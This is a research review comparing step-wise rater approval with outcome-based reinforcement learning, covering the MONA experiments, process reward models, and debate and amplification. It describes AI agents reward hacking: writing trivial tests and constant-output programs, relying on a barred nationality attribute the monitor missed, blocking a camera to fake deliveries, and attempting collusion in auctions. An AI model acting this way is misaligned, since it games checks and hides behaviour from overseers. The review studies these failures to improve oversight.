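Training on outcomes also leaves blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that were trained to beat KataGo and won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well in general. Their most effective trick, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it in time to prevent its capture.

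The attack could still beat KataGo when KataGo searched more deeply, using ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defence, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. None withstood newly trained attackers. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move. After the developer added positions from that attack too, another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps per move. Humans can easily handle all the shapes involved correctly.

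A competent human rater could therefore have given KataGo information it hadn't learned from millions of games. KataGo probably hadn't learned it because ordinary self-play rarely produces these rings, so their outcomes had little influence on the network. This is a good argument for using human ratings alongside outcomes, but a weaker one for replacing outcomes with ratings, because a person who can spot this blunder still can't match KataGo in ordinary play. The attackers also found the weakness by training on outcomes, with a reward for beating KataGo, and human experts understood it only afterwards.

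### How far the lesson carries

In Go and chess, an agent trained on an unaided expert's scores would probably be much weaker than one trained on outcome reward. The same may not be true of other long tasks, because board games suit outcome reward unusually well.

The first advantage is the amount of data. In three days AlphaGo Zero played about 41 times as many games as Beheim's database contains for human players since 1600. Reliably distinguishing a move that wins 50% of the time from one that wins 51%, using results alone, takes roughly 20,000 games with each. AlphaGo Zero, at 19 games a second, could play that many in about 35 minutes. For a task where each attempt takes a month and attempts run one after another, the same comparison would take over 3,000 years. A learner can reduce the number of attempts it needs by generalising across similar situations, but where outcomes are slow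 and scarce, even a mediocre rater may provide a better signal than outcomes do.

Games also have an exact reward. The rules define winning, so a bizarre move that reliably wins is a good move and not a reward hack.

People can still understand some surprising moves. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan reviews a game that the program played against itself, with analysis from the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. One move looks so odd that Fan assures readers it is not a misprint. The two professionals conclude that another unusual exchange doesn't lose anything. A rater could approve such moves in training after careful analysis, even if the rater's first impression was wrong.

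But these experts knew that the moves came from a program stronger than any human. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study also saw AlphaZero's real continuations, and were not shown any plans that looked convincing but lost. Their approval shows that people can come to accept good moves, but not how many bad moves they would accept from the same source. Zhou told DeepMind (2017) that AlphaGo's play had made professionals feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". A rater with that attitude would no longer reject Move 37 immediately, but might also approve an equally strange move that loses.

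## What happened when step approval was tested directly against full-horizon training?

In Go the reward is exact, so when a large number of results contradict a rater's judgment of a move, the rater is wrong. By contrast, for the MONA experiments, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which the outcome reward has a known flaw. They measured separately how well each agent did what the researchers wanted.

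### Identical scores in both arms

Farquhar and colleagues gave the step-wise and full-horizon agents identical scores, so that better feedback could not explain the step-wise agent's better behaviour. Only full-horizon training passed later scores back to earlier steps.

Two of the tasks use Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, and each episode has only two steps. A rater scores the first step without seeing the second. The second step's score depends on whether the agent's code passes its tests in one task, and on whether its loan decision matches the recorded answer in the other. The step-wise agent therefore still learns its last step from an outcome. These tasks test whether an agent can learn an early step without later rewards, which is a narrower question than whether it can learn without outcomes at all.

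### Easy tests and short programs

In the coding task, the agent wrote tests and then a program that should pass them. There were 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that the agent never saw.

The rater was another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash. It gave each of the agent's tests 1 point if the test was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 if it was neither. The average became the approval for the first step. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Typical programs lost between 0.2 and 1.0 to this length penalty, so it could cancel the entire reward for passing every test, although Farquhar and colleagues call it small.

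In ten runs of each method, full-horizon training earned more reward during training than step-wise training, but its programs did worse on the reliable tests.

In the transcripts from after 300 to 400 training steps, both agents made fewer obvious mistakes, but the full-horizon agent was already writing narrower tests than the step-wise agent. When asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of each word, the full-horizon agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the step-wise agent also tested whole sentences and single letters.

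By about step 500, the full-horizon agent was hacking heavily. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The step-wise agent called Python's sorting function, which takes eight more characters and so adds 0.016 to the length penalty. Later, the full-horizon agent settled on programs that always return the same value. Replacing a correct 300-character program with a 40-character one would reduce the penalty by 0.52.

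The scoring also gave the full-horizon agent little incentive to write good tests. The approval counted only a tenth as much as the program's score. Even if the rater had given easy tests a 0, the agent would have lost at most 0.1, which a shorter program could easily make up for. The weighting can't have this effect in step-wise training, because the agent never trades one step's score against the other's.

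Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so a failure to find them doesn't explain why the step-wise agent avoided them. But the rater's foresight explains little of it either. The rater gave easy tests and thorough tests the same score, so it couldn't have taught the agent to write thorough ones. The step-wise agent probably wrote reasonably broad tests because Gemini already tended to, and nothing in its training pushed it the other way. If Gemini had started with a habit of writing trivial tests, the rater's approval would not have corrected it.

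The agent's starting point was also artificial. Gemini had already been trained so much on similar problems that it had no room to improve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore wrote in its instructions that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, so that training could make it better. Without this instruction, full-horizon training still produced the hack, while step-wise training avoided it but taught the agent nothing new.

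The researchers believe that the instruction affected learning in subtle ways. Because the rater was the same model without the instruction, it started as a better programmer than the agent. The step-rated agent was probably recovering skills the model already had for some of its progress, so the experiment is poor evidence that such an agent can surpass its rater.

### Loan decisions with a barred attribute

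For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues generated fictional applications. They first set the right answer to "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of the answers. They gave each applicant a nationality that depended only on the final answer. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the final answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it 100% of the time.

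The agent decides from its own summary of the application, and a monitor lowers the summary's score for any reference to nationality, which the agent isn't supposed to use. A decision earns 1 if it matches the recorded answer and −1 if it doesn't, so the best possible average without using nationality is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

In five runs of each method, the step-wise agent scored about 0.4 and the full-horizon agent scored well above that. To find out why, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The full-horizon agent's reward fell sharply, while the step-wise agent's barely changed. Full-horizon training had taught the model to rely on nationality, which was barred, although the monitor flagged almost nothing in either agent's summaries.

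The approval again had very little effect. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent could learn almost nothing from them. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the results were much the same.

The step-wise agent was safe because the reward for its decisions never trained its summaries. This protection failed when the approval was based on decisions a frozen model made from those summaries. The step-wise agent learned largely on the second step, from outcomes. A frozen Gemini model that made decisions from the same summaries earned only about half as much reward.

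### How accurate does the approval have to be?

The third task, Camera Dropbox, depends more on foresight because its episodes last up to 50 steps. An agent pushes two boxes around a four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can also block the camera with one box and then deliver both.

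| Behaviour | Reward used in training | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one box in view of the camera | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera, then deliver both boxes | 2 | 0 |

Both columns leave out the cost of the steps.

Farquhar and colleagues built a perfect rater by computing the best policy for the intended reward and using that policy's value in each state as the approval. They computed the agent's policy by value iteration instead of training it by trial and error, so they could set its optimization horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards, anywhere from 1 to 50.

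With perfect approval and a horizon of one step, the agent delivered a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. The approval stayed the same, so a perfect rater did not prevent this hack once training included enough of the later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues then added normally distributed noise to the approval, with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon produced good performance without hacking, and they conclude that inaccurate foresight can work.

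The one-step agent is so sensitive to noise because the rewards are so small. Suppose one move brings the delivery a step closer and another takes it a step further away. The true values of the two resulting positions differ by only 0.02. If the errors are independent, the better move gets the higher approval about 56% of the time when ε is 0.1 and about 51% of the time when ε is 0.9.

A longer horizon helps because the moves that prepare for delivering a box then get credit for the real reward. So when the approval is very noisy, the agent succeeds more because of outcomes than because of foresight. A further experiment supports this interpretation. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent trained with very noisy approval (ε = 0.9).

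These errors also follow no pattern, unlike the consistent mistakes a human rater is likely to make.

Larger grids made both the intended behaviour and the hack harder to learn, but the general pattern stayed the same. Farquhar and colleagues also built a version with four partly see-through boxes, where the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning it. A developer could use this to choose a horizon, but would have to guess how many steps the simplest unknown hack takes. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

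Another version of the main comparison used a neural network trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. On average over ten runs, the step-wise agent learned to deliver one box and the full-horizon agent learned to hack. In a separate test, the step-wise agent started with a policy that always hacked. It unlearned the hack in about as many training steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. Step-wise training can therefore remove a hack the agent already knows, at least when the approval is perfect.

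### Replacing the perfect rater with a learned one

No real rater has the value function of the best policy. Heath, an independent researcher, examined a more ordinary rater in his March 2026 follow-up study of Camera Dropbox. The first two rows of the table come from data the original team released, so they confirm what that data shows but are not a new replication. The third row is Heath's own best result with learned approval.

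| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

His learned rater uses two simple statistical models, which take the time, state and action and estimate the probability of intended behaviour and of hacking, respectively. The approval is the difference between the two estimates. The rater learned from examples already labelled as hacking or intended behaviour, an advantage that a real rater might lack. Much of MONA's appeal is that it should work even if the rater can't recognise a hack.

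Heath attributes the low success rate mainly to too little training. His runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 full-length episodes. Most settings were each run only once, and all the results come from one small gridworld.

Short training also makes the absence of hacking hard to interpret. To hack, an agent has to block the camera and then deliver two boxes. An agent that delivers one box in 12% of episodes is unlikely to manage that, whether or not its training discourages it. Heath acknowledges this, and adds that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent behaviour. Training an agent with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps could separate these explanations. If it also succeeded about 12% of the time, the training was too short, but if it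 did much better, the problem was the learned approval.

### When passing rewards back gains nothing

Full-horizon training doesn't always produce the hack that its designers expect. In a task that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The winner of each auction was rewarded with the difference between its limit price for that auction and the price it paid. Each agent was guaranteed to have the higher limit in half of the auctions.

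An agent that learns from one auction at a time should start low and bid up to its limit, and the step-wise agents did. The researchers expected full-horizon agents to collude, because both would earn more if whoever had the higher limit won each auction for a penny. These agents did try colluding, sometimes by openly telling each other their limits, and their rewards rose when it worked. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits.

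Farquhar and colleagues suspect that no hack emerged in the auctions because of the training setup, which involved two learning agents and much longer episodes than the other language-model tasks. Without a hack, the auctions couldn't test whether step-wise training would prevent one. The three main tasks were designed to produce hacks, so their results don't show how often full-horizon training would lead to hacks in ordinary use.

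Step-wise training can also outperform multi-turn RL at the task itself. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) introduces Cobalt, which trains language models to write code over several turns. Cobalt collects a reference model's attempts, cuts them off partway, and trains a model to write the next program from each of those points. It beat two multi-turn RL methods. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by up to 9.0 percentage points for one 8-billion-parameter model and up to 6.2 points for another.

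Cobalt treats multi-turn coding as "one-step recoverable", which roughly means that a bad turn does limited damage because the next one can repair it. In such a task, an agent loses little by focusing on the next program. This is encouraging for step-wise training, but the study doesn't test a rater's foresight, and many long tasks contain mistakes that the agent can't undo. Reward hacking still occurred, and the researchers added altered attempts to the training data to reduce it.

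### The plans that none of these tasks contained

The MONA experiments show that imperfect approval can beat a flawed outcome reward. They don't measure how much capability an agent loses when its rater fails to recognise a good plan, because none of the tasks has a good plan that a rater would miss. A rater would easily see the value of writing thorough tests, basing a decision on income and expenses, or pushing a single box into the hole. In every task, the extra reward that full-horizon training finds doesn't reflect better performance on the intended task.

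In the two-move game, this is like making the 9 a bug every time, so the rater's ignorance never does any harm. Camera Dropbox has the longest episodes, but its perfect rater knows the best policy for the intended reward, so it can understand any good plan.

A better test would include a good plan and a hack, neither of which the rater can foresee. For example, researchers could add a legitimate shortcut to Camera Dropbox that begins with a seemingly wasted move, and take the approval from a policy that hasn't learned the shortcut. An agent trained over the full horizon would probably find both the shortcut and the camera trick. An agent with a horizon of one step should miss both, since the approval would favour the ordinary route from the first move. An agent with a horizon of a few steps might find the shortcut and still miss the camera trick, but only if the shortcut paid off sooner.

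## Do the step rewards used to train reasoning models show that foresight is enough?

The MONA experiments are a small part of the research on step scores, most of which concerns reasoning models, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers train process reward models (PRMs) to score each step of a written solution, and compare them with outcome reward models (ORMs), which learn from whether the final answer was right. PRMs often perform better, which seems to favour step approval, but how strongly depends on what the scores measure and where they come from.

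### Valid steps and promising steps

Suppose a model has to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100° and starts by rewriting tan 100° as sin 100°/cos 100°. A rater can check whether this step is valid (correct given the steps before it) and judge whether it is promising (makes a correct final answer more likely). Only the second judgment needs foresight, because many other rewrites are just as valid and the rater has to work out which of them help.

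Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, took this problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their solver, a version of GPT-4, got it right about once in a thousand attempts, because it is hard to choose the useful identities. Even so, their PRM picked out a correct solution from 1,860 finished attempts. It didn't need foresight to do this, because if every step in a finished solution is valid, the answer is right, however unlikely the approach looked at the start.

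Validity is less helpful for choosing the next step. When Lightman and colleagues began collecting data, raters labelled several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of correct steps that made very little progress. The researchers then had raters label complete solutions instead.

### What human step labels have shown

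*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the right answer. This gave 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

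In the table, each model wrote 96 solutions to every problem, and then either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

| Model trained on | Solution selected by | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
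| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. For example, one solution got the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures in the last column are approximate because raters often disagreed about what counted as faulty.

For the model trained on human solutions, the ORM was nearly as good as the PRM at avoiding faulty reasoning. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to check whether steps were valid, even though it was trained only on final answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

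Lightman and colleagues used far more feedback. Their raters labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The raters knew the correct final answers but had no reference solutions. They called a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The resulting process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it was right on 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions.

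The experiment by Lightman and colleagues is good evidence that step labels produce better judges, but the improvement may not depend on foresight. Only the difference between positive and neutral labels measures how promising a step is, and counting neutral steps as bad instead of good only changed the main result from 78.2% to 77.4%. Lightman and colleagues also used the scores only to select among finished solutions and deliberately didn't train the solver on them, so their experiment doesn't test whether step labels can teach a model to find better solutions.

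### Step scores that come from outcomes

Human step labels take a lot of time to produce. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling steps for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check difficult mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) notes that most step labels come either from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is its promise rather than its validity. It estimates this potential from eight continuations. A language model finishes the solution eight times from that step, and a program compares each result with the known answer. The soft score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. The hard score is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

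Suppose that before the solution has any steps, 2 of 8 completions are right. The model then writes three steps:

| Step | Valid? | Correct completions | Hard score | Soft score | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | Yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Restates the question | Yes | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | No | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 | −0.625 |

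The slip gets the full hard score because one completion happened to correct it. Even if only 10% of completions from a step succeed, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard scores because these were easier to implement. Reinforcement learning with the PRM still raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% using an ORM.

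These labels came from checking completions of the solution against an answer key, so no rater had to foresee anything. The trained PRM predicts whether a new step is promising, but it learned to do so from outcomes. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar approach in programming, where CodePRM gets its step labels from tree search and the results of running code.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to label every step in a solution and then predict whether the final answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction about the answer and doesn't need completions from each step. The model still learns to label the steps, because finding errors helps it predict the result.

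### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) noted in *Rewarding Progress* that automatically labelled PRMs had so far improved on ORMs by only 1% to 2%. They argued that a step's reward should be the change in the success rate (the advantage), as in the last column of the table, rather than the success rate itself (the Q-value). Under the soft score, restating the question earns 0.75 even though it makes no progress. When they trained models on success rates measured with a strong solver, the models learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. Using advantages as the step rewards would avoid this.

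The reward also depends on which model finishes the solutions. If the agent finishes its own, training on the changes in success rate gives the same update as outcome reward alone, because ordinary reinforcement learning already estimates those changes. Setlur and colleagues therefore have a separate model, the prover, finish the solutions, and they add the changes in its success rate to the outcome reward.

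A prover can be too strong to give useful step rewards. Suppose the prover in the example gets several tries at each completion and succeeds if any of them is right. With four tries, its success rate rises from 68% to 99.6% after the equation and falls to 41% after the slip. With 32 tries, its success rate stays above 98% throughout, so the equation gets almost no reward and the slip lowers the rate by only 1.4 percentage points. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a prover with 2 billion parameters worked best for training both a model of the same size and one with 9 billion parameters.

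The same problem could affect a human rater who scores steps by asking whether they could finish the task themselves. A very capable rater could recover from almost any mistake the agent makes, so good and bad steps would get such similar scores that small rating errors could put a bad step above a good one.

With a suitable prover, the step scores improved accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. This is strong evidence for dense credit, or feedback on many steps instead of only on the final result. But the step scores come from counted successes and the outcome reward stays in the objective, so the result isn't evidence for rater foresight. Setlur and colleagues consider it critical to keep both the step scores and the outcome reward, because earlier methods that used only the prover's scores mainly taught an agent to imitate the prover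 or improve on it somewhat.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 gave up process reward models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried process reward models (PRMs) and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose this design partly because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

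DeepSeek had three objections to process reward models (PRMs). Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Training against a learned PRM also leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM takes more computing power. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, and it cautioned that its own failure with them doesn't show they can't work.

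Only the second objection is about the rater's judgment. The third applies to any learned reward, and DeepSeek avoided learned outcome reward models on reasoning tasks for the same reason. So its decision is better evidence for using checkable answers instead of learned scores than for rewarding outcomes instead of steps. DeepSeek used learned reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program could check the answer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

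DeepSeek's failed attempt to copy AlphaGo's search is more informative about foresight. DeepSeek trained a value model to guide the search through partial answers. But text allows far more continuations than a chess position, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one precise enough for the solver to keep improving.

Later work has made the most progress where it only has to check that a step is valid. *LeanPRM* trains its verifier on step labels from Lean, a program for checking formal proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the PRM with programmed checks on each operation, partly because a learned PRM can be gamed. These checks can show that a step is valid, but not that it is a good choice.

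*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that rewarding only final answers encourages models to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it. Step checks could fix this problem. The paper recommends penalising this process as well as rewarding the final answer, but it hasn't tested whether outcome reward causes the behaviour.

### Step scores for agents that use tools

Validity is less useful for judging an agent's actions. A web search is neither true nor false, and it can be sensible even if it finds nothing. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the correctness of an agent's action is not clear-cut, so researchers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

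*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to accept or correct each step before the agent continued. They marked a step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer. This definition mixes validity with promise, but it does require foresight, because the later steps did not yet exist.

In a related experiment, PRMs were better than ORMs at picking the best attempt, by 19% for a base model's attempts and 11% for a fine-tuned model's. However, these PRMs were trained on a language model's labels instead of the human ones, and they only ranked finished attempts. Training an agent on the human labels, one action at a time, would test foresight more directly.

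*CLIFT* (2026) trains web agents on step scores from a judge that sees several completed attempts at a task before scoring their steps, so the ratings are made in hindsight. Training also passes later scores back to earlier steps. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic to advise an agent partway through a task, and rewards the critic only for the final result. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) seeks to assign credit without a verifier, and notes that earlier methods assume step labels, verifiable outcomes or an external task reward.

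Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, use step judgments only to redistribute credit from outcomes. They start from GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and compares each result with the group's average. Every step in an attempt then gets the same advantage *A*, which is positive if the attempt did better than average and negative if it did worse. Their method, TASPO, gives step *t* the advantage

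$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,w_t$$

where the weights *w<sub>t</sub>* are positive, stay close to 1 and average 1 over the attempt.

To set the weights, a language model extracts advice from the successful attempts and checks that it applies to the attempt being scored. TASPO then measures how much more likely the agent would be to take each action after reading that advice. Suppose the four actions in a successful attempt, from best to worst supported, get 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8 times the credit for the success. If the attempt had failed, with an advantage of −1, the same actions might get −0.8, −0.9, −1.1 and −1.2. So even an excellent action in a failed attempt gets a negative score, though a smaller one. In the two-move game, an agent that plays Sacrifice and then Obvious would still be discouraged from playing Sacrifice.

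On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 86.3% of the time when trained with TASPO, compared with 74.2% with GRPO. When every attempt at a task fails, TASPO has no advice to use and falls back on GRPO. The improvement shows that step judgments can usefully divide credit among steps after outcomes have determined whether there is any credit to assign.

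### Experiments without an outcome reward

Yang and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a teacher model scores each token the agent writes by how likely the teacher was to write it, and the agent learns to match the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information about the task. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld from a separate comparison, in which GRPO and TASPO did slightly better than in the main results.

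| Method | Teacher | Outcome reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | Yes | 75.0% |
| Self-distillation | Same model with extra information | No | 28.1% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 76.4% |
| Distillation | Qwen3-32B | No | 83.6% |
| GRPO and self-distillation | Same model with extra information | Yes | 81.7% |
| TASPO | Same model with extra information | Yes | 87.9% |

Self-distillation alone barely improved on the untrained model's 21.9% success rate. In a set of question-answering tests, it reduced the model's accuracy from 31.7% to zero. But distillation from a much larger teacher beat outcome reward.

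Dense scores succeeded here without outcome reward, but this shows the value of imitating a good teacher more than that of foresight. The scores measure how closely the agent follows the teacher, not how much a step helps. The smaller teacher had probably also learned the task from outcomes. Qwen2.5-7B completes 12.5% of the tasks without training and 78.9% after GRPO, so a student that reaches 76.4% is much more likely to have learned from the GRPO-trained version.

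The closest experiment to training on a rater's step scores is an older one by Uesato and colleagues, who treated each step as its own episode. At each step, the model generated 96 candidates, the PRM picked the best one, and the solution continued from there. They then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions. As in MONA, later scores did not affect which earlier steps were chosen.

After step-wise training, the model got 34.4% of problems wrong when it gave a single answer to each, down from 41.1%. Training directly on final answers did about as well, reducing the error rate to 35.0%, and training on an ORM's scores reduced it to 31.2%.

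However, outcomes had already influenced the step scores. The PRM began as a copy of the ORM because there were few human labels. The raters had seen reference solutions, and the researchers used final-answer errors to choose the best of five rounds of training. The problems also probably required little foresight, since a valid step in a short word problem is usually a useful one.

These kinds of evidence differ in how much they support the claim that rater foresight can replace outcomes:

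| Evidence | Support for the claim |
|---|---|
| Human step labels that help select finished solutions | Little, because checking validity is usually enough |
| Step scores from counted successes | None, because outcomes supply the scores |
| Outcome credit that step judgments redistribute | Little, because outcomes still decide whether an attempt was good |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Some, if a teacher that can already do the task is available |
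| Step-wise training on a PRM's scores | Some, but only on short problems and with a PRM that had partly learned from outcomes |

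## Can AI assistance, search or decomposition raise the ceiling?

The rater who values the position after Sacrifice at 2 doesn't know how strong Hidden is. An assisted rater might learn this before scoring Sacrifice, from AI critics, a debate, a search through possible continuations, or helpers who each answer part of the question. The rater would then give Sacrifice a 9, and the agent would learn an opening that the rater alone would have rejected. But if the knowledge of Hidden's strength comes from observed results, foresight hasn't replaced outcomes.

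### Splitting the question into easier ones

A rater who can't tell whether Sacrifice is a good move could ask helpers which replies it allows and what each reply earns, then pick the best reply. No helper has to understand the opening. The rater will find Hidden this way as long as somebody asks about every reply and the helper who looks at Hidden can see what it earns.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, trains models to do this on a large scale. Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021):

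1. A person does many small tasks, and a model learns to imitate the person.
2. The person takes on bigger questions, splits them up and passes the parts to the model.
3. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together.
4. The person passes parts of still bigger questions to the second model, and the process repeats.

Each round adds a layer to an imaginary hierarchy of people who delegate to each other. If each person asks five sub-questions, the seventh model imitates a hierarchy with 15,625 people in its bottom layer, although the real person handled only one question at a time.

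Decomposition gets its extra foresight from a large amount of human-like thinking, divided into short pieces. It fits MONA well because nobody has to observe what a step led to. It assumes that hard judgments split into parts that somebody can answer without understanding the whole. Errors must also stay rare, because if a judgment needs 100 correct sub-answers and each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right only 37% of the time.

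The early evidence for decomposition came from tasks that clearly split into parts. In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei used amplification to train models on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The models learned only modestly more slowly than models trained on the right answers, but a hand-written program split the problems into parts. In 2021, OpenAI researchers split whole books into sections and had a model summarise each section, then summarise the summaries. Raters could check a summary without reading the book. Only about 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones, perhaps because a theme that runs through a novel may not stand out in any one section.

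Some judgments may not decompose. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting the next word of a document. A model may predict the most likely word without being able to list the patterns that make it likely. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice is hard to decompose for the same reason. Helpers could check every move in the line, but the calculations that led AlphaZero to favor the final position are spread across a neural network.

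Even when a judgment can be broken into pieces, there may be too many to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a computation written out so that people can judge it may be too long for an AI to produce, even if the version that another AI can judge is short.

### Letting two models argue about a step

Debate avoids this length by examining only the part of the argument that two models disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and a second model, the critic, claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it. The critic then disputes a line of the trace that calls a library, and the argument narrows to which version of the library is running.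 A human judge can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the change.

In a debate over how to rate Sacrifice, the critic might point out that it earns only 2 if Obvious follows. The defender answers that Hidden follows instead. The debaters supply the foresight, so the judge only has to check what Hidden earns. Both models are trained to win the judge's verdict, so the score doesn't have to include any real consequence of the step. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can in theory settle far harder problems this way than alone.

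Simple written criticism already helps raters find flaws. Recchia and colleagues report that raters who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than raters who didn't. The tasks were fairly simple, though, and flaws in harder work may take more expertise to find.

Debate has also improved judges' accuracy. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two debaters quoted from it. Model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges 88%, compared with 60%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year. Judges did better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

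This is a problem for step approval, because neither debater can quote what hasn't happened yet. They can quote a program's code, a contract or the rules of a game, so debate should help most when a step's consequences follow from evidence like that. It should help much less with predicting how a customer will react to an email in three weeks.

Debate can also favour answers that are easy to defend. In the next-word example, Recchia and colleagues suggest that a debater might choose a less likely word because that word is easier to defend. Similarly, an agent rated by debate may learn to prefer steps with good arguments over better steps that it can't justify.

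### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, had no fix for it, and thought it might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

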